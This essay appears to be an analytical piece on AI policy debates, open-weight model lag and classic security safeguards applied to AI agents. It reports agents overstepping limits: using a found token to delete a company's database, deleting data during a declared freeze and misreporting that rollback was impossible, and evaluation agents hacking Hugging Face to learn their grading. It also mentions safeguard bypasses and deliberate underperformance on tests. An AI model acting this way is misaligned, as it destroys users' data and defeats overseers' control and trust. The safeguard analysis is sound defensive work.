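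The US government once tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to programs that find security holes on a scale no human could match. These programs have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better. Both tools do only what their users want, so they are better evidence about controllable AI than about an AI that acts against its users.

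Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to achieve because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they think the US government has so far handled badly. Officials may therefore be choosing between a restriction and doing very little. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a restriction can give governments only "a few months", so they will need better defences anyway.

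### How much time a restriction buys

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reports a longer lag in hacking ability for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's earlier estimates appear in *Open-weight models*.

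| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The lag depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The figures in the table also count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have had it privately for some time before. Even so, "a few months" is about right.

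A developer that withholds a model can gain roughly this much time, but a government may gain less. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, about three months more than Kimi. If the United States had banned open-weight models, anyone could still have downloaded the higher-scoring Kimi, so by this measure the ban would have gained no time. Controls on chip exports might slow Chinese developers, but these figures don't show how much of the lag comes from them.

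In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. The model could develop sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, GLM-5.3 was released with similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

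The defenders used those months well, but finding a vulnerability protects people only once a fix reaches their computers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A hospital with no security staff may install updates long after they are sent. Restricting access therefore helps more if someone also helps such organizations prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run.

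The lag between closed and open-weight models matters mainly for misuse. The AI Futures Project expects companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do. If that is right, the first AI that nobody can control will be inside a leading company, and a ban on open models won't prevent it.

### Control and distribution

Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a similar conflict between control and distribution. Fear of terrorists or runaway AI is a reason to restrict access, while fear that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else is a reason to spread access widely, including to the press and to the bodies that oversee governments. Barak expects neither extreme to work well and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. For example, he supports limits on what models will say about biological weapons, to "buy time"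 for better defences.

He also imagines how a broad restriction might end. After a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. This is only a story, but the disaster in it comes from how people react to the restriction and to one another, rather than from anyone losing control of a superintelligence.

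In Barak's preferred form of distribution, a company can run a model on its own computers and let millions of people use it without releasing the weights. The company can then watch for misuse and cut off access. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but the risk of exposing the whole plan is a much stronger deterrent. This arrangement spreads the benefits of AI while keeping a way to stop it, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's concern because it leaves the company with a great deal of power.

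### The gamble in waiting

Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to plan for what comes after controllable AI. They compare doing so to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which would have been futile, and expect that people will be better able to prepare later. The AI Futures Project disagrees with them most about self-improvement. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become far more capable as a result, which would leave little time to prepare. But it also argues that waiting would be unwise even if the danger were decades away, because some problems take decades to solve. People now wish, for example, that earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly. If preparing for superintelligence takes longer than the warning lasts, people who wait for the warning won't be ready in time.

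Waiting is also riskier when a failure can't be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from small failures. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly steals them, they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it. The AI Futures Project replies that companies aren't always so careful. In 2025 an untested update made Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, call itself "MechaHitler", and it was soon back in use. The AI Futures Project fears that humanity will get "exactly one chance" with a superintelligence. Resilience means recovering from harm, which people couldn't do if they had permanently lost control. A less competitive market or a delayed product would be much less harmful than that.

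Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that ordinary defences, such as secure infrastructure, will protect against misaligned AI. This assumes transfer in the opposite direction, from weaker, non-adversarial systems to adversarial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project compares this approach to relying on basic web security against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that an AI can't remove the outside limits on its power by improving its own design. Events in 2026 weaken the first claim. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the Internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Like Mythos 5's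 attack, this happened in a test, not in a deployed product. But neither case involved a superintelligence, and an alert maintainer was enough to stop Mythos 5's code.

The guide also says that if it is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, which is a reason to take some precautions against superintelligence. But those precautions could also cause permanent harm. A small group that used exclusive access to AI to take over a country might be very hard to remove, so a policy that concentrates power isn't the safe choice just because it guards against superintelligence.

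### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that governments should choose a policy by estimating how likely each future is and comparing costs and benefits. Insurers can price car accidents from past records, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but there is neither a past record nor a precise model of AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

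They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

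The AI Futures Project answers that estimates for nuclear war are subjective too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as easily outside China. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as safety. That is a little unfair, since they want governments to make gathering evidence a priority. But waiting for evidence about AI is safe only if the evidence arrives before an irreversible mistake, and astronomers had seven years to measure the path of the asteroid YR4.

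Narayanan and Kapoor also have to judge how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is, because their recommendation of open release "for now" makes sense only if they think one is unlikely to arrive soon. Instead of using probabilities, they propose choosing policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. This rule supports most of their first three groups of policies. It counts against strict nonproliferation and, given the dangers they describe, against open release as well.

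Their objection is strongest when nobody knows whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. A rough probability may be enough if a government only needs to know whether the danger is above some break-even level, but it doesn't help with a licensing scheme that might either slow a dangerous project or drive it into secrecy. Incident reporting raises much less of this doubt, because it is hard to see how it would make a catastrophe more likely.

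Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination would meet that standard. The principle would rule out many ordinary regulations if applied strictly. It is more persuasive as a reason for governments to explain the evidence behind a restriction to the people it affects.

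## Safeguards that carry over, and how to decide on the rest

Narayanan and Kapoor look for government policies that would help whether or not AI stays controllable. A company that runs AI agents can do the same with its safeguards. Computer security has had several for decades that limit the damage from a program, whether it is hostile or faulty. Recent accidents with AI agents show what can happen when these safeguards are missing.

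### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the access the job requires. The paper is about unauthorised use, but the first reason it gives for least privilege is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Least privilege also leaves fewer privileged programs for anyone to misuse or for an auditor to check.

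PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, had an accident of this kind in April 2026. It was using a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found a token, which is a password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to delete the company's live database at Railway, its hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing the problem it was working on.

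Railway offers tokens with several levels of access. A token for the project's test environment alone would not have reached the live database, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design didn't make it obvious which level to pick, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

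Accounts differ on whether AI was to blame for a similar accident at Amazon. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replies that the interruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one region. It blames a role with misconfigured access and says the same problem could have occurred with any tool, "AI powered or not". If so, a correctly limited role would have prevented the interruption, whether Kiro or an engineer made the mistake.

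Amazon now also requires a second person to review access to live systems. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a safe-deposit box with two keys. If different people hold the keys, one accident, deception or breach of trust isn't enough to open the box. But the review takes time, and the second person may approve requests without reading them, as many users of Claude Code did.

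Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designing systems to refuse anything that hasn't been explicitly allowed. A mistake in a list of permissions usually draws complaints soon because it blocks something useful, whereas one in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed until it does harm.

### Isolation

Isolation puts a barrier between systems so that a failure in one can't spread to another. Saltzer and Schroeder describe how a computer can keep programs out of one another's memory. The hardware stores the first address a program may use and the number of addresses after it, and checks every memory access against those two numbers. Only a supervisor program can change them. The same check stops both a faulty program that calculates a wrong address and a malicious one that tries to read somebody else's data.

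In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

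The warnings could work only if the agent followed them. Replit kept test data and live data in one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so nothing else protected the real records during an experiment. Replit soon began separating the two automatically, and according to its current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. An agent that ignores every instruction can still wreck the test data, but it no longer has a direct connection to the live data. SaaStr points out that the changes still don't enforce a freeze on the program's code.

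Isolation interferes little with the work here because a programmer can do most of it on test data. It interferes more when the job depends on live information, as it does for the hospital's air-gapped scheduling assistant.

### Separate backups and reversible actions

A company that can't prevent every deletion can still keep a copy of its data somewhere else. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups. Crane complained that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and it eventually recovered all the data,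 but by then PocketOS had been through a 30-hour outage.

A separate backup is useful only if it works. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. According to a Swedish newspaper's sources, an AI agent with access to the production server deleted it. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and not AI. Whoever was responsible, a trial restoration might have exposed the faulty backup in time. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that normal use doesn't reveal flaws in protection, which is one reason they want protection mechanisms to be simple enough to inspect line by line.

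Railway's dashboard already had a further safeguard, which gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a database. The agent instead used the API, the interface for other software, which deleted databases immediately. With the dashboard's delay, the mistake would probably have been a nuisance instead of a 30-hour outage. Accidents seldom allow such a direct comparison of a system with and without a safeguard. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

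Lemkin recovered his data too, by rolling the database back to an earlier state. The agent had told him this was impossible. It may have made this up or may not have known about the feature, since it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A user who believed the agent might have given up, so people should be able to find and test the undo function without asking the AI.

Some actions can't be undone. A company can restore a database from a backup, but it can't make a secret private again after an agent has published it. Backups also give thieves another copy to steal, and a 48-hour delay before deletion hurts anyone who needs private data erased immediately.

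### Limits that need no guess about intent

Least privilege, isolation, backups and undo functions limit the harm a system can do, whatever the cause. A narrow access token makes some of the worst behaviours impossible, and a backup reduces H(s, b), the harm from behaviour b under safeguard s, for those that remain. These safeguards work even if nobody knows whether the system is hostile, confused or following a bad instruction. They also don't require the system to be clever enough to respond to an incentive or notice its own new abilities.

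These accidents show that such measures address failures that real agents have. They became public because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how many other accidents the measures prevent.

Measures designed for mistakes may still fail against an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder describe computers that prevented mistakes so well that any breach was probably deliberate, and deny that such computers were secure at all. An undo function protects against an agent that deletes a database by accident, but a hostile agent might alter a few records a day until every backup contained the false ones. A hostile superintelligence might also get past the limits themselves, as it might an air gap.

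### Bertsimas and Sim's price of robustness

Other safeguards have large drawbacks, but a designer can sometimes reduce these by accepting partial protection. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) shows how to make this tradeoff for plans that depend on uncertain numbers.

Suppose a lorry carries ten crates that should each weigh 100 kilograms but may be up to 10 kilograms heavier or lighter. A planner who assumes all ten are as heavy as possible leaves 100 kilograms of capacity unused. Bertsimas and Sim add a number, Γ (gamma), for how many quantities may take their worst values at once. With Γ = 3, the planner leaves 30 kilograms unused. The lorry then cannot be overloaded if at most three crates are heavier than expected. If more are, the load may still be within the limit, because other crates may be lighter than expected.

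In their larger example, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items, each of which may weigh up to 10 percent more or less than its estimate. A planner who trusts the estimates gets a load worth 5,592, but it will be too heavy about half the time. Protection has the following price:

| Γ | Chance of exceeding the weight limit, at most | Value of the load | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
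| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

If Γ is fractional, the weight of one more item can rise part of the way to its worst case. Reducing the risk to about half a percent lowers the value by 1.5 percent, a little over a quarter of the loss from complete protection.

The discount is this large because there are many items and their errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. Under those assumptions, the chance of exceeding the limit with n uncertain quantities is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep that chance below 1 percent, Γ must be about 105 for 2,000 quantities, 34 for 200 and 8 for 10. A planner with only ten crates therefore has to prepare for nearly the worst case.

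The probabilities no longer apply if one faulty scale has understated every weight, or if somebody is picking heavy crates on purpose. Copies of the same AI model may also make the same mistake, so a company that runs 200 copies would be unwise to choose Γ as if their errors were independent. Like the hybrid fault models for flight computers, the method saves money only if the designer knows something about which failures occur together.

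### A break-even rule

Many safeguards can't be bought in parts. For a decision to adopt one or leave it out, let p be the chance that the system is adversarial and B the harm that the safeguard would prevent if so. Let H be the harm it would add if the system is ordinary, and C its cost in either case, with all three in the same units. The safeguard is worth adopting if

pB > (1 − p)H + C.

The two sides are equal when p = (H + C)/(B + H). If B is 1,000 and H and C are both 5, that is 10/1,005, or about 1 percent. Changing one term at a time moves the threshold as follows:

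| Change | Adopt if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| B rises to 10,000 | 0.1% |
| B falls to 100 | 9.5% |
| H rises to 50 | 5.2% |
| H falls to 0 | 0.5% |
| C rises to 50 | 5.5% |
| C falls to 0 | 0.5% |

The harm a safeguard adds matters almost as much as its cost here, because if a system has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, there is a 99 percent chance that the added harm will occur.

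For the hospital's air gap, B is fairly small because a scheduling assistant can do limited damage, while H is large because staff would be working from old lists. With B = 50, H = 20 and C = 5, the air gap is worth having only if the assistant has more than a 36 percent chance of being hostile. Even people who distrust probability estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for AI catastrophes, could probably agree that the chance is lower than that.

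H can also be negative, because some safeguards prevent accidents in ordinary systems. If H is −5 and C is 5, the threshold is zero. If H is lower than that, the safeguard is worth using even when the system is certainly not adversarial. This is usually true of a narrow token, which takes a few minutes to set up and could have prevented a 30-hour outage at PocketOS.

B is the harm that the safeguard would prevent, which makes it harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Suppose a hostile superintelligence would do 1,000,000 units of harm and the safeguard would stop it one time in a thousand. B is then 1,000. Someone who used the full 1,000,000 as B would get a threshold of 0.001 percent and adopt almost any safeguard. In practice the one-in-a-thousand figure would be a guess, so the threshold would be no more reliable than that guess.

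B also depends on the safeguards already in place. If restricted access and separate backups would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, an expensive monitor could prevent only the remaining 100 units, and its threshold rises from 1 to 9.5 percent. It therefore makes sense to install the cheap general measures first and judge the expensive ones by how much of the remaining harm they would prevent.

### Safeguards triggered by capability

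As models become more capable, they could do more harm, so B grows and a safeguard that wasn't worthwhile before may become so. Leading AI companies handle this by tying stronger safeguards to the results of capability tests. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

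OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what it would do at the Critical level, and that High capability in AI self-improvement triggered only security controls.

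Capability tests give more information about B than about p, since a model that could do great harm may have no tendency to do it. Their focus on capability makes them practical, because capability is easier to measure than intent. But using these tests to trigger safeguards may impose burdensome ones on a capable and well-behaved model.

A company may also apply the safeguards too late. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous skill doubles every four months, the company tests for it every three months, and the safeguard takes five months to build. If the company starts building when a test shows half the dangerous score, the safeguard may not be ready until four months after the model reaches the dangerous score. To be sure of having it in time, the company would have to start at a quarter of that score. Tests can also understate an ability if the testers don't know how to bring it out or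 if the model performs badly on purpose.

Harm can also occur before release. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another. A safeguard that begins at release, as OpenAI's framework allows at the High level, would have come too late to prevent either attack.

Adding a safeguard too late can do more harm than adding it too early. If B = 1,000 and H = C = 5 per month, each month without the safeguard loses about 40 units when p is 5 percent, and each month with it loses about 9 when p is 0.1 percent. Being four months early then loses slightly less than being one month late, which supports setting the trigger low, at least for safeguards that a company can later remove.

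OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes strengthened safeguards early. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was already strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology, and in 2026 it was taking the same approach to critical hacking abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

But a company that writes its own triggers can also change them. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further test had confirmed they were sufficient. Some revisions made the thresholds more precise. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically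 accelerating progress.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made larger changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on published risk reports, outside reviewers and a safety roadmap, and lists its recommendations for the whole industry separately. Anthropic (2026) says the changes respond to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but says the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Outside reviewers can reveal that a safeguard is late, but the company still has to put it in place.

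These frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so their triggers are a poor guide to when a company should restrict tokens or separate its backups. The Replit agent that deleted a database in July 2025 was far weaker than today's models, and it needed no dangerous skill because it already had permission to change the database.
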